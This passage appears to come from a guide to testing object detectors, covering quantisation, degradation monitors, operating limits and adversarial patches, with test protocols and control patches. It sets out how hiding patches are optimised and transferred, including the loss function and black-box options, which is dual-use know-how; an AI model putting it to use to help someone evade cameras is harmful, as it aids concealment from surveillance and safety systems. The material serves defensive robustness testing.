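In August 2025, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov tested this with five sizes of YOLO12 on COCO in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*. The table gives mAP for the 32-bit and 8-bit versions, calculated from their clean scores and relative losses.

| Model size | Clean | Medium blur | Low noise | Medium noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
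| Nano | 40.5 / 33.3 | 35.2 / 28.9 | 30.6 / 23.5 | 16.5 / 13.1 |
| Small | 47.6 / 41.1 | 41.7 / 36.4 | 38.8 / 31.4 | 25.2 / 21.5 |
| Medium | 52.3 / 48.5 | 45.8 / 43.2 | 45.3 / 40.2 | 35.7 / 31.0 |
| Large | 53.5 / 50.8 | 47.3 / 44.8 | 47.1 / 41.4 | 37.6 / 35.6 |
| Extra-large | 55.1 / 52.0 | 48.6 / 44.2 | 49.0 / 45.5 | 40.1 / 34.0 |

Karimov and colleagues conclude that 8-bit models are consistently more sensitive to noise. This is true of losses measured as a share of the clean score, which is lower for the 8-bit models. In points of mAP, the gap between the 8-bit and unquantised models grew under low noise for four of the five sizes, but shrank under medium noise for three. Blur narrowed the gap for every size except extra-large, where it widened from 3.1 to 4.4 points. For the smaller models, most of the accuracy loss from quantisation is already present on clean images.

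Calibrating with a mixture of clean and degraded images raised the extra-large model's mAP under medium noise from 34.0 to 36.2 but lowered it on clean images from 52.0 to 50.3. For the other sizes, mixed calibration made almost no difference except in two contradictory low-noise values, where it appears to help the large model by 5.5 percentage points and hurt the medium one by 4.8. Since these two models' other scores change by at most 0.1 points, the two values may be errors, and the large model's low-noise score in the table is uncertain.

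The compression result also needs checking. Most models lost less than 2% of their mAP under JPEG compression at qualities between 20 and 45, whereas Gandor and Nalepa's detectors lost 21–27% at quality 25. Newer models may be more robust to compression, but a difference that large could also mean the software compressed the images less than intended.

On the NVIDIA RTX 2070 used for the tests, the 16-bit versions ran slightly faster than the 8-bit versions at every size and lost almost no accuracy. Results may differ on a processor designed for integer arithmetic, so developers should measure speed and accuracy on degraded images using the device they intend to sell.

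### A worked example of operating limits

A detector's operating limits are the range of image conditions in which tests have shown that it meets its requirement. The following numbers are invented. The roadside camera's requirement is again a recall of 90%. The tester records clips of fully visible people, groups the people by their height in the image, and encodes each clip at four constant rate factors (CRF). Each combination of height group and CRF is one cell of a grid and contains 400 pedestrians, each from a different clip.

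As in a test of a single condition, a cell passes only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval reaches 90%. With the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, this sets a minimum for the measured recall:

minimum recall = 0.90 + 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ n)

In a test with 400 pedestrians, a detector needs a recall of at least 93.0% to pass. The minimum would be 96% with 100 pedestrians and 91.5% with 1,600, so a larger test lets a detector pass with a smaller margin. The table shows recall in per cent, with passing cells in bold.

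| Height in the camera image | CRF 22 | CRF 32 | CRF 37 | CRF 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 pixels or more | **98.0** | **97.5** | **97.0** | **94.0** |
| 60–79 pixels | **97.5** | **97.0** | **95.5** | 91.5 |
| 40–59 pixels | **95.5** | **95.0** | 92.0 | 84.5 |
| 30–39 pixels | **93.5** | 91.5 | 85.0 | 71.0 |
| 20–29 pixels | 84.0 | 79.5 | 68.5 | 49.0 |

Three cells have a recall above 90% and still fail. Separate tests would have missed the most dangerous region. The detector passes a compression test at CRF 42 with large pedestrians and a size test at CRF 22 with pedestrians 30 pixels tall, but it finds only 71% of pedestrians 30 pixels tall at CRF 42.

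The formula for pixels on target turns the passing cells into distances for this camera.

| Compression | Minimum height | Limit for an adult (1.7 m) | Limit for a child (1.2 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRF 22 | 30 pixels | 113 m | 80 m |
| CRF 32 | 40 pixels | 85 m | 60 m |
| CRF 37 | 60 pixels | 57 m | 40 m |
| CRF 42 | 80 pixels | 43 m | 30 m |

If the system has to warn drivers about children 50 metres away, CRF 32 is the strongest of the four settings it can use.

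A band's recall is an average, and a person at its lower edge is harder to find than one at its upper edge, so the bands near the limit should be narrow. One of the 20 cells may pass by luck. The tester can guard against this by accepting a cell only if every easier cell, with larger people or weaker compression, also passes. False detections also need a check at each CRF. If the limit is one false box per 100 frames, a test with no false boxes in 300 independent frames gives 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. These limits hold only for fully visible people in the weather and light of the recordings. Partly hidden pedestrians need a separate grid.

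### What several video frames add

A camera sees each pedestrian in many frames, and a warning system may need only one detection. If the detector finds a pedestrian in any single frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one detection in n frames is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.7 and five frames, this is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, so a detector that fails the 90% requirement on single frames would appear to pass easily.

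But the frames are not independent. A pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark hedge looks much the same a fifth of a second later, at nearly the same size and often behind the same car. Suppose three-quarters of pedestrians are easy to detect, with p = 0.9, and a quarter are hard, with p = 0.1, so the average is still 0.7. Over five frames, the detector finds almost all of the easy pedestrians but only 41% of the hard ones. It misses 14.8% of pedestrians overall, about 60 times the 0.24% that the formula predicts. Even this calculation underestimates the misses, because it treats each pedestrian's frames as independent.

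Accepting a single detection also increases false alarms. If 1% of frames contain a false box and the errors are independent, about 5% of five-frame sequences will contain at least one. Requiring detections in three of the five frames would remove most isolated errors, but it would lower recall in the example to 75%. It also would not remove repeated errors, such as a litter bin that resembles a person and may be misdetected in every frame.

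The tester should therefore measure the result over time directly. Each pedestrian counts once, as found if the system raises its warning before a set deadline and as missed otherwise. The pass rule from the grid then applies to the number of pedestrians.

### How a running system can notice degraded input

Operating limits are useful only if the system can detect when it is outside them. It can measure some conditions directly, such as the encoder setting, the exposure time and the distance along the road, but not fog, a dirty lens or a focusing fault. The detector's confidence scores are a weak substitute for direct measurements, because a badly degraded picture may produce no boxes, just like an empty road.

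Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, added a small network that judges the condition of the picture from the detector's own internal features. It turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding. Training brings together the embeddings of different scenes with the same sequence of degradations and pushes apart those with different damage. The network thus learns to respond to the damage and largely ignore the scene. The average embedding z₀ of clean images then serves as a reference, and the warning score for a new image with embedding z is

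score = 1 − cosine similarity(z, z₀)

The operator sets the alarm threshold using clean images. The table shows the share of degraded COCO images that raised no alarm when the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of clean images. Each degraded image had one of several corruptions, and the comparison uses the confidence scores of a RetinaNet.

| Monitor | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
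|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New monitor on YOLOv10 | 26% | 20% | 21% | 12% | 9% |
| Detector confidence | 90% | 86% | 79% | 67% | 53% |

The monitor added 0.67 milliseconds per image, about 4% of the total processing time, and did not change the detector's output. The main measure was the chance that a degraded image scores higher than a clean one, where 50% is guessing. The monitor reached 89% at severity 1 and 97% at severity 5. A much simpler alternative, an ordinary classifier trained on the same features to separate clean from degraded images, came fairly close, at 85% and 90%.

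Results were worse for real weather, with the same measure ranging from 64% to 91% for heavy rain, heavy snow and dense fog in three driving datasets. Adding simulated weather to the training raised the range to 72–97%. Without that training, the monitor scored 51% on light snow, no better than guessing. It also barely detected darkening at four of five levels. At the fourth level it scored 51%, although Becker and colleagues' separate measurements imply that pixels were typically about 30 brightness steps darker. For a street camera at dusk, the exposure settings would be a better signal of darkness.

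A high monitor score doesn't mean that detection has failed. Across 120 combinations of degradation and severity, damage that the monitor recognised more easily generally caused larger losses of mAP, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The linear correlation was only 0.41, because the monitor recognises many degradations almost perfectly whether they reduce mAP a little or a lot. For some corruptions, the score falls as severity increases. Stronger Gaussian noise generally produced a lower average score than weaker noise, so no single threshold can separate tolerable from intolerable noise.

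The system also needs to handle false alarms, since a 5% rate at 25 frames per second means 75 a minute. Fog and dirt last much longer than a frame, so the system can average the score over a minute before reacting, but a scene that the monitor scores as unusual could still trigger it continuously. Becker and colleagues tested only single frames, and they note that changing the camera may require a new threshold.

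The score also describes the whole image, so a sharp, well-lit frame gets a low score even if the only pedestrian in it is 15 pixels tall or almost entirely behind a van. For those cases, the system has to rely on the distance limits from the grid and on information about which parts of the road the camera can't see.

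## How adversarial patches work and who could use one

An adversarial patch has a pattern that someone has created with an optimisation program to make a particular model fail, whereas compression, distance and parked cars reduce a detector's accuracy by accident. Because a patch's effect depends on its pattern, two patches of the same size in the same place can have very different effects, so a test needs a control patch without the optimised pattern.

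Two studies compared adversarial patches with a control patch of random noise. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a square patch that hides people from the detector. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, adapted the method to aircraft seen from above. Both studies attacked YOLOv2 and used software to paste the patches into images. They treated the detector's output on the unpatched images as correct, so the result without a patch is 100 by definition.

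| Target and patch | Measure | No patch | Random noise | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, patch on the body | Recall | 100 | 87.1 | 26.5 |
| Aircraft, patch a fifth as wide as its box | AP | 100 | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| Aircraft, patch a tenth as wide | AP | 100 | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Aircraft, patch a fifth as wide, beside the aircraft | AP | 100 | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The pattern on the large patch on top of the aircraft added less than the pattern on the smaller patch. Noise the size of the large patch removed 47.7 points, and the pattern removed another 46.7. On the smaller patch, the pattern removed 56.2 points more than noise did. Without the noise control, the large patch would seem to have by far the strongest pattern. Noise is also an unusual texture that may itself disturb a detector, so a second control in plain grey would help separate that effect from the effect of covering part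 of the aircraft.

### What the optimisation minimises

For a patch that hides something, the general objective is to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss(P) = E[S(A(P, x, t))] + α × L_print(P) + β × L_smooth(P)

P is the patch, x is a photograph that contains the target, and t is one random set of viewing conditions, such as position, size, angle and lighting. A is the photograph with the patch pasted in under those conditions, and S is the highest detection score the model then gives the target. E is the average over many photographs and sets of conditions. The weights α and β set how much the last two terms count. The model stays fixed, and only the patch changes.

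The first term uses the highest score because a person remains detected as long as one box stays above the confidence threshold. Thys and colleagues compared three versions of this term. Minimising YOLOv2's objectness score, its estimate that a box contains any object, gave the recall of 26.5% in the table. Minimising the score for the class "person" gave 77.6%, and minimising the product of the two scores gave 39.3%. Patches that target the class score tend to make the detector replace "person" with another label. One such patch resembled a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one.

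Researchers call the averaging *expectation over transformation*. An attacker needs it because they can't control the camera's angle and distance once the patch is in place. Suppose one pattern lowers a person's score to 0.05 from the front but leaves it at 0.90 from three other angles, while another lowers it to 0.30 from all four. The averages are 0.69 and 0.30, so the optimisation selects the second pattern, although the first works better from the front.

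A patch works best under the conditions included in that average. Adhikari and colleagues rotated their patches through a full circle, because an aircraft can face any direction in an overhead image, and most of the resulting patterns were circular. They also tested the large patch at the size of the small one, where it lowered AP by 23.6 points more than noise did. This was less than half the effect of the pattern optimised for that size.

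The smoothness term is the total variation of the patch, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

L_smooth = Σ √((p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))²)

It is zero for a uniform colour and large for noise. Fine detail rarely survives between the print and the detector. The person-hiding patch was about 40 cm wide. In the image from the roadside camera of the earlier examples, it would be 80 pixels wide at 10 metres and 16 at 50 metres. If the software then shrank the frame to 640 pixels, the patch at 50 metres would be only 5 pixels wide and would lose any detail much finer than a fifth of its width.

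The printability term measures how far each pixel p is from the nearest colour c that a printer can reproduce:

L_print = Σ min |p − c|

The printability term in the optimisation sums each pixel's distance from its nearest printable colour, so a pixel 0.2 away adds 0.2 and a printable pixel adds nothing. Without this term, the printed patch may differ from the optimised pattern.

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) examined what these terms contribute by placing patches in computer reconstructions of real scenes. Averaging over realistic viewing geometry let a patch work from a wider range of views. The other two terms mainly made the patch smoother or easier to print. This comparison probably understates the value of printable colours, because the digital patches were never printed.

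An attacker can add another term to the optimisation objective to make the patch less conspicuous, but this usually weakens the attack. When Adhikari and colleagues penalised strong colours, the small patch became much less effective.

### From a toaster sticker to hidden people

The first adversarial examples for neural networks changed every pixel of one particular image by a small amount. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead optimised a conspicuous sticker that worked in any image. An image classifier labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but changed its label to "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was on the table. A picture of a real toaster, used as the control, was far less effective.

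A single very prominent object can decide a classifier's result, but detectors proved harder to fool. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN on altered signs that had fooled a classifier, and both still detected them. The classifier received images already cropped to the sign, whereas a detector has to draw its own box around a sign that can appear at many sizes and positions.

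Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found in *DPatch* that the toaster sticker didn't disturb Faster R-CNN either. That model classifies about 20,000 candidate regions per image, and the sticker affects few of them. They therefore optimised a 40-by-40-pixel patch to attack the boxes and the labels together, so that the detector would treat the patch as the only object in the picture. One version lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on PASCAL VOC from 75.1 to 0.98. The paper reports that another version lowered YOLO's mAP from 65.7 to zero, but the paper's scores for the 20 classes average 3.4.

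In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) point out a more serious flaw in DPatch. Its pixel values could fall outside the range an image can contain, so nobody could print or even display it. When they limited DPatch to valid colours and placed it at random, it lowered YOLOv3's AP50 on COCO from 55.4 to 39.6, only slightly more than a random image did. Their own patch, which covered roughly 4–8% of the picture, lowered it to 13.8. They summarise this as a drop from 55.4 to single digits, but the single-digit score, 7.2, was measured at a higher confidence threshold, where the clean score was 40.9. In live webcam video, a printed version of their patch suppressed detections of objects it didn't touch, though it had less effect on distant ones.

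In the same year, Thys and colleagues published a patch that hides people from detectors. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had mostly targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in clothing, pose and size, so the researchers optimised the patch over photographs of many people. Someone could then print it on cardboard and hold it in front of their body. It worked well in the researchers' own footage, but only when positioned correctly on the body.

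### Hiding, mislabelling and inventing objects

| Aim | Example | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | A person carries a patch and the detector returns no box for them | Recall for the patched objects at the working threshold |
| Mislabelling | The detector finds a stop sign but labels it as something else | Share of patched objects with a wrong label |
| Inventing | A sticker on a wall produces a box labelled "stop sign" | False boxes per frame, compared with a control patch |

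Hiding and inventing often go by other names. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) calls them disappearance and creation attacks, and *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) calls them hiding and appearing attacks. One patch can also do both, as DPatch did when it produced a false object and suppressed the real ones.

A test should score each of the attacker's aims separately, because the consequences differ. If a car's detector labels a bicycle as a motorbike, the car still has an obstacle to brake for, but if the detector returns no box, the car may not brake. A drop in mAP doesn't show which error occurred. An invented object that appears in one frame in a hundred can hardly change mAP, even if it makes a car brake each time.

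*Seeing isn't Believing* defines an attack's success rate as the share of all video frames in which it works. With a hiding attack that has a 90% success rate, the detector therefore still finds the object in one frame out of ten, which may be enough to raise an alarm. An inventing attack that succeeds in only 10% of frames could also cause an alarm.

### What the attacker knows about the model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to submit images and read the results. A grey-box attacker falls in between, for example by knowing the architecture but not the weights.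 A developer who fine-tunes a public YOLO model and says so in the product's documentation gives outsiders a good deal of grey-box knowledge.

White-box attackers can calculate how each pixel affects the score. Black-box attackers have two other options. One is to query the model many times and keep the changes that lower its scores. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, making a new patch for each image. They report success on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer detector. They counted an attack as successful if the confidence of the image's top class fell by at least 0.25 and ended at 0.10 or lower, so an attack could succeed by changing the label as well as by removing the box. The Faster R-CNN result needs checking because the paper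 gives a typical fall in confidence of only 0.075 for that model, well below the 0.25 required for success.

Many attackers lack the access needed to query a detector. Someone walking past a camera on a pole, for example, can't see the detector's confidence scores. To use this method, an attacker would have to buy the same product or find the model in an online service.

The other option is to optimise the patch on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target, which researchers call transfer. A patch often weakens in transfer because it is tuned to one network's features and boxes. Another network may have learned different features, divide the image into different cells or resize the picture differently. It may also lack a class that the pattern depends on, so the teddy-bear patch is less likely to work on a detector whose training data had no teddy bears. Some of the effect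 still transfers because models trained for the same task learn similar distinctions.

Early results conflict on how well a patch made for one model works on another. Brown and colleagues needed larger stickers to fool classifiers they hadn't optimised against, and a printed sticker fooled a third-party phone app only when it filled much of the picture. Thys and colleagues found that their patch transferred poorly from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN. Liu and colleagues reported almost perfect transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN, but their patches contained impossible pixel values, which may disrupt any network. Adhikari and colleagues cite later work in which patches for YOLO also fooled Faster R-CNN, and optimising against several detectors at once improved transfer.

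A product's developer has access to the model and can run the white-box test, which estimates the worst case. Testing with patches optimised on other public models gives a better estimate of what an outsider could achieve. If only the white-box patches work, keeping the model secret partly protects the product, and the developer should expect to lose that protection if the model leaks.

### Questions that decide whether to test

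A patch test takes time and specialist skill, and six questions help to decide whether it is worth the effort:

1. Who gains if the detector fails?
2. Can that person put a large enough patch where the camera will see it?
3. What do they know about the model, and can they practise on a copy?
4. Would people notice the patch and do something about it?
5. Is there an easier way to get the same result, such as covering the object?
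6. What does the whole system do after one miss?

**Road signs.** Anyone can reach a sign, but few people besides vandals and those who want to cause a crash gain from confusing passing cars. Those cars run different models, so one patch is unlikely to affect them all. A bin bag over the sign hides it from every car and from human drivers too. A patch is less obvious, since drivers may still read the sign correctly and never report it. Brown and colleagues suggest that people might mistake a patch for art. The sixth question matters most here. A car can tolerate a missed sign if it also has a map, checks several frames and has an attentive driver. If a vehicle relies on the camera alone, its developer should test patches as well as dirty, damaged and covered signs.

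**Monitored premises.** A burglar has a clear motive to avoid detection and can carry a patch in. A guard would notice someone holding a large coloured square, but many sites use a detector because no guard is watching. The burglar could also stay out of view, cover the lens or hide behind a plain sheet instead of using a patch. With the person-hiding patch, the detector still found about one person in four in single images, so the burglar's chance of success depends heavily on how many detections the system needs before it raises an alarm. A patch test is justified if the camera is the only alarm, but less urgent if door contacts and motion sensors would catch the same intruder.

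**Overhead imagery.** An army that wants to hide its aircraft has a strong motive, ample resources and full access to them. Adhikari and colleagues note that analysts may see only the images that the software flags, so even a conspicuous patch could go unnoticed. But the army is unlikely to know which detector its opponent uses, and it can already use hangars, decoys and camouflage nets. Adhikari and colleagues call patches a realistic alternative to nets, although their experiment used one known detector and no printed patch, which is too little to support that claim. Scale is also an obstacle, since a patch a tenth as wide as a 15-metre fighter's bounding box would measure about 1.5 metres, or 5 pixels at 30 cm per pixel. A military user should still test for patches, because a capable opponent has good reason to try them and an analyst may never see an aircraft that the detector misses.

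Thys and colleagues name fall detection for elderly people as a use where attacks are unlikely. Hardly anyone gains from hiding a care home resident who has fallen, and an intruder who wanted to could unplug the camera. Blankets, furniture and poor light will cause far more missed falls, so the developer's testing budget is better spent on those.

### Documented attacks

Evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input to mislead a deployed model, happen outside laboratories. Vassilev and colleagues describe several prominent cases. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, which included face recognition. People used masks, deepfakes and pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, prosecutors said that a man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.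 A study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain found 100 adversarial examples. Their makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

None of these cases involved an adversarial patch against an object detector. The NIST list is a selection, so it doesn't prove that no such attack has taken place. It does support asking the fifth question, because criminals with a financial motive used wigs and cropped pictures rather than optimised patterns. The taxonomy's introduction also mentions cars that swerved into oncoming lanes and stop signs misclassified as speed limit signs, but those were research demonstrations.

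### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

The NIST taxonomy, published in March 2025, is voluntary and explicitly sets no legal standard. It defines terms and describes attacks and countermeasures. It doesn't recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application. A company can use it to describe its assumed attacker in standard terms, but it doesn't contain a test for adversarial patches or a pass mark.

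The EU AI Act is binding, but the relevant duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces these duties. Paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Accidental damage falls mainly under paragraph 4, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment.

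Adversarial patches fall under paragraph 5, which requires resilience against unauthorised people who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its behaviour or output. The technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to cause a mistake, explicitly including adversarial examples. Cybersecurity measures must also suit the circumstances and the risks. A provider therefore needs a reasoned answer to the threat questions, but the article doesn't prescribe a patch test for every detector or set a minimum score. Paragraph 2 leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

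These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, cites delays in the technical standards that providers need in order to comply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027, for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

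The Omnibus also narrows the definition of "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. The system's intended purpose must now be to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A roadside camera that warns drivers of pedestrians would probably meet that definition, but one that only counts cars to improve traffic flow probably would not, even if both ran the same detector.

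## Testing patches from simulation to field trial

If the threat questions justify a patch test, the tester usually starts with software and goes outdoors only if the patch keeps working. Each stage adds conditions missing from the previous one and costs more.

| Stage | What it adds | Main cost | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital insertion: software pastes the patch into existing photographs | Large numbers of exact image pairs, with and without the patch | Computing time | The pattern does no more harm than a control patch, even when it is large and faces the camera |
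| Rendered or reconstructed scene | Correct perspective as the camera moves around a patch fixed to a surface | Photographing the site and building a 3D model | The patch works only from positions that the real camera will never have |
| Print or screen in a laboratory | Real colours, lens, sensor and image processing | A controlled room, something to carry the patch, and staff time | The patch does no more harm than the controls at the distances and angles of use |
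| Field trial | Sun, shadow, weather, movement and the complete camera system | A closed site and a crew | There are enough passes to decide whether the system meets its requirement |

A tester can also stop if a printed patch defeats the detector at every distance that matters, because the developer then has enough evidence to start working on a defence.

A patch that fails in the digital stage may be a poor patch. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) made patches for ten aircraft detectors and tried each patch on all ten. The patch optimised on YOLOv5n, the smallest YOLOv5, lowered that model's AP only to 83.9, whereas a patch optimised on YOLOv3 lowered it to 75.4. A white-box attack is therefore not always the strongest, so a tester should try patches from several models before stopping at this stage.

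### Clean baselines and control patches

At every stage, the tester needs results for the same scene without a patch and with three control patches of the same size in the same place:

- A plain grey, white or black patch measures the effect of covering part of the object.
- A random-noise patch shows whether any busy texture disturbs the detector.
- An ordinary picture, such as a poster, shows whether the optimised pattern does more than something people already carry.

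The effect of noise varies greatly between detectors. The table shows AP when Lian and colleagues pasted patches onto aircraft, with each detector's result on clean images counted as 100. Each optimised patch is used against the detector it was made for.

| Detector | Noise | Optimised pattern | Extra loss from the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2 | 6.3 | 87.9 |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9 | 83.9 | 10.9 |
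| YOLOv5x | 96.6 | 73.9 | 22.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4 | 32.9 | 48.5 |
| SSD | 75.7 | 25.1 | 50.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1 | 73.6 | 15.4 |

Noise lowered YOLOv5x's performance by about 3 points and SSD's by about 24. Without the noise control, SSD's full 75-point loss would be attributed to the pattern, which caused about 51 points of it.

A patch's measured effect also depends on the control it is compared with. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared their optimised patch with noise, grey and white controls on COCO images. YOLOv5's mAP was 60.1 with noise, 58.9 with grey, 53.8 with white and 23.6 with the optimised patch. The optimised patch lowered mAP by 36.5 points relative to noise but 30.2 relative to white, so it is safer to report the comparison with the most harmful control.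 Their table has no scores for unpatched images, so it doesn't show how much the covering alone reduced accuracy.

Testers leave out ordinary pictures more often than any other control. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that a patch should have a larger effect than a print-out of some other object or texture, but they did not test any such print-outs.

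In physical tests, the controls should be on the same paper as the patch and have roughly the same average brightness. The tester should also switch between the patch and the controls in random order. Otherwise, the effect of a cloud arriving halfway through the session could be mistaken for an effect of the pattern.

### What counts as a successful attack

Detectors miss some objects without any patch, especially distant ones. Yuan and Zhang therefore subtract those failures:

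attack gain = failure rate with the patch − failure rate without it

The following example uses invented numbers. Five people each walk past a camera four times with a patch, stopping at ten marked spots, and the camera takes one frame at each spot. This gives 20 passes and 200 frames. They then repeat the walks without a patch and with a plain control. The detector misses the person in 140 frames with the patch, 40 without it and 60 with the control.

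| Definition of success | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the person in a frame | 140 of 200 | 70% |
| The same, counting only frames in which it finds the person without a patch | 104 of 160 | 65% |
| Attack gain over no patch | (140 − 40) of 200 | 50 points |
| Gain over the plain control | (140 − 60) of 200 | 40 points |
| The detector misses the person throughout a pass | 4 of 20 | 20% |
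| The detector finds the person in fewer than three frames of a pass | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| A person gets through at least one pass undetected | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| A person gets through every pass undetected | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The same recordings give success rates from 0% to 70%, depending on how success is defined. The relevant result is 20% for an alarm that sounds after one detection and 45% for one that needs three. The per-frame result is useful for comparing patches, but it doesn't show how often an intruder would get past.

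Frames from one pass are not independent, so this test has at most 20 independent trials. A result of 4 in 20 has a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 42%.

### One fixed patch in a reconstructed scene

Digital insertion often pastes a patch as though it always faced the camera. A patch on a real sign becomes narrower as the camera moves to the side. AdvScene, the framework that Yuan and Zhang published in May 2026, reproduces this in a model of a real place:

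1. The tester photographs the unpatched scene from many positions. Software turns the photographs into a 3D model made of small, soft-edged coloured blobs, a method called 3D Gaussian splatting.
2. An existing attack method optimises a patch for one chosen photograph, the anchor view.
3. The software transfers the patch to the model by recolouring blobs on the object's surface and adding new ones. It keeps them attached to the surface and penalises changes elsewhere.
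4. A virtual camera moves through the scene while the patch stays fixed, and the tester records where the attack succeeds.

To check the method, Yuan and Zhang printed patches and attached them to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book. They took about 305 photographs per scene and rendered the model from the same camera positions. The table compares the success rates with those from flat pasting, which warps the patch to fit the view and lays it over the rendered image. Angles are measured from straight ahead.

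| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Flat pasting | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
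| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Flat pasting predicted 60% success for close, oblique views, where the printed patch almost never worked, but it underestimated the patch's success in all three head-on groups. Weak results from digital insertion are therefore a poor reason to stop testing a pattern unless it does no more harm than the controls.

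AdvScene's headline figure of 99.3% agreement overstates its accuracy because it compares only the overall averages, 45.3% and 46.0%, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel. On the same measure, flat pasting scores 93.5% despite its 60-point error. Across the eight groups, AdvScene was off by an average of 6 points, still clearly better than flat pasting, which was off by 19.

AdvScene was least reliable beyond 3 metres, where it overestimated success by 15 to 17 points. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the 3D model matter more when the object covers fewer pixels. They base their main conclusions on shorter distances, but street cameras mostly film people from more than 3 metres away.

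At angles of 45° or more, the printed patch almost never worked within 1 metre but, oddly, succeeded in 67% of images at 1–3 metres. With only seven scenes, the groups may contain different objects, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of angle.

This check used an image classifier and counted only cases where the label changed to one the attacker had chosen. The tests on detectors rest on the assumption that the agreement also holds for them. In those tests, Yuan and Zhang attacked YOLOv8 and RT-DETR in 59 object scenes and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. They rendered 2,457 views per scene, varying nine camera properties such as direction, distance and zoom.

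The attack gain was generally largest near the anchor view and fell as the camera turned or moved away. Rotating the camera around its own line of sight made little difference, because the patch kept its size and shape. In driving scenes the gain fell faster and unevenly, since a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. The two detectors also failed in different views. For a fixed camera, the tester should therefore sample the positions where people walk and report the result for each, because an average over all possible views would include many that never occur.

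### A screen and cardboard figures

A reconstructed scene leaves out printing faults, reflections and changes in lighting. Laboratory tests include some of these, but patches are hard to compare fairly when a person has to hold each one in exactly the same way. To avoid this problem, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, mounted a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures of celebrities so they could show several patches in turn without moving anything.

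Their November 2025 protocol uses six figures in a room with controlled lighting. The camera records from 2 to 9 metres away, at up to 45° to either side and up to 20° above or below. The tester takes the highest detection score in each frame, then averages these scores for each patch. A black screen and random noise serve as controls.

Bagley and colleagues compared the person-hiding patch of Thys and colleagues with two of their own, made of small areas of uniform colour. All three targeted YOLOv2. The new patches usually lowered the detection score more, but the results varied erratically with distance. At long range, the patches tended to lose their effect, while the figures became harder to detect even without an optimised patch. Without these controls, a low score at 9 metres could look like a successful attack. In a separate trial with real people, the patches failed in most of the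 shifted or rotated positions.

The average score does not show how often the detector finds a person. If one person scores 0.1 and 0.9 in alternate frames and another scores 0.5 in every frame, both average 0.5, but at a threshold of 0.6 the detector finds the first in half the frames and the second in none. Testers who use this protocol should also report the share of frames in which the score is above the working threshold.

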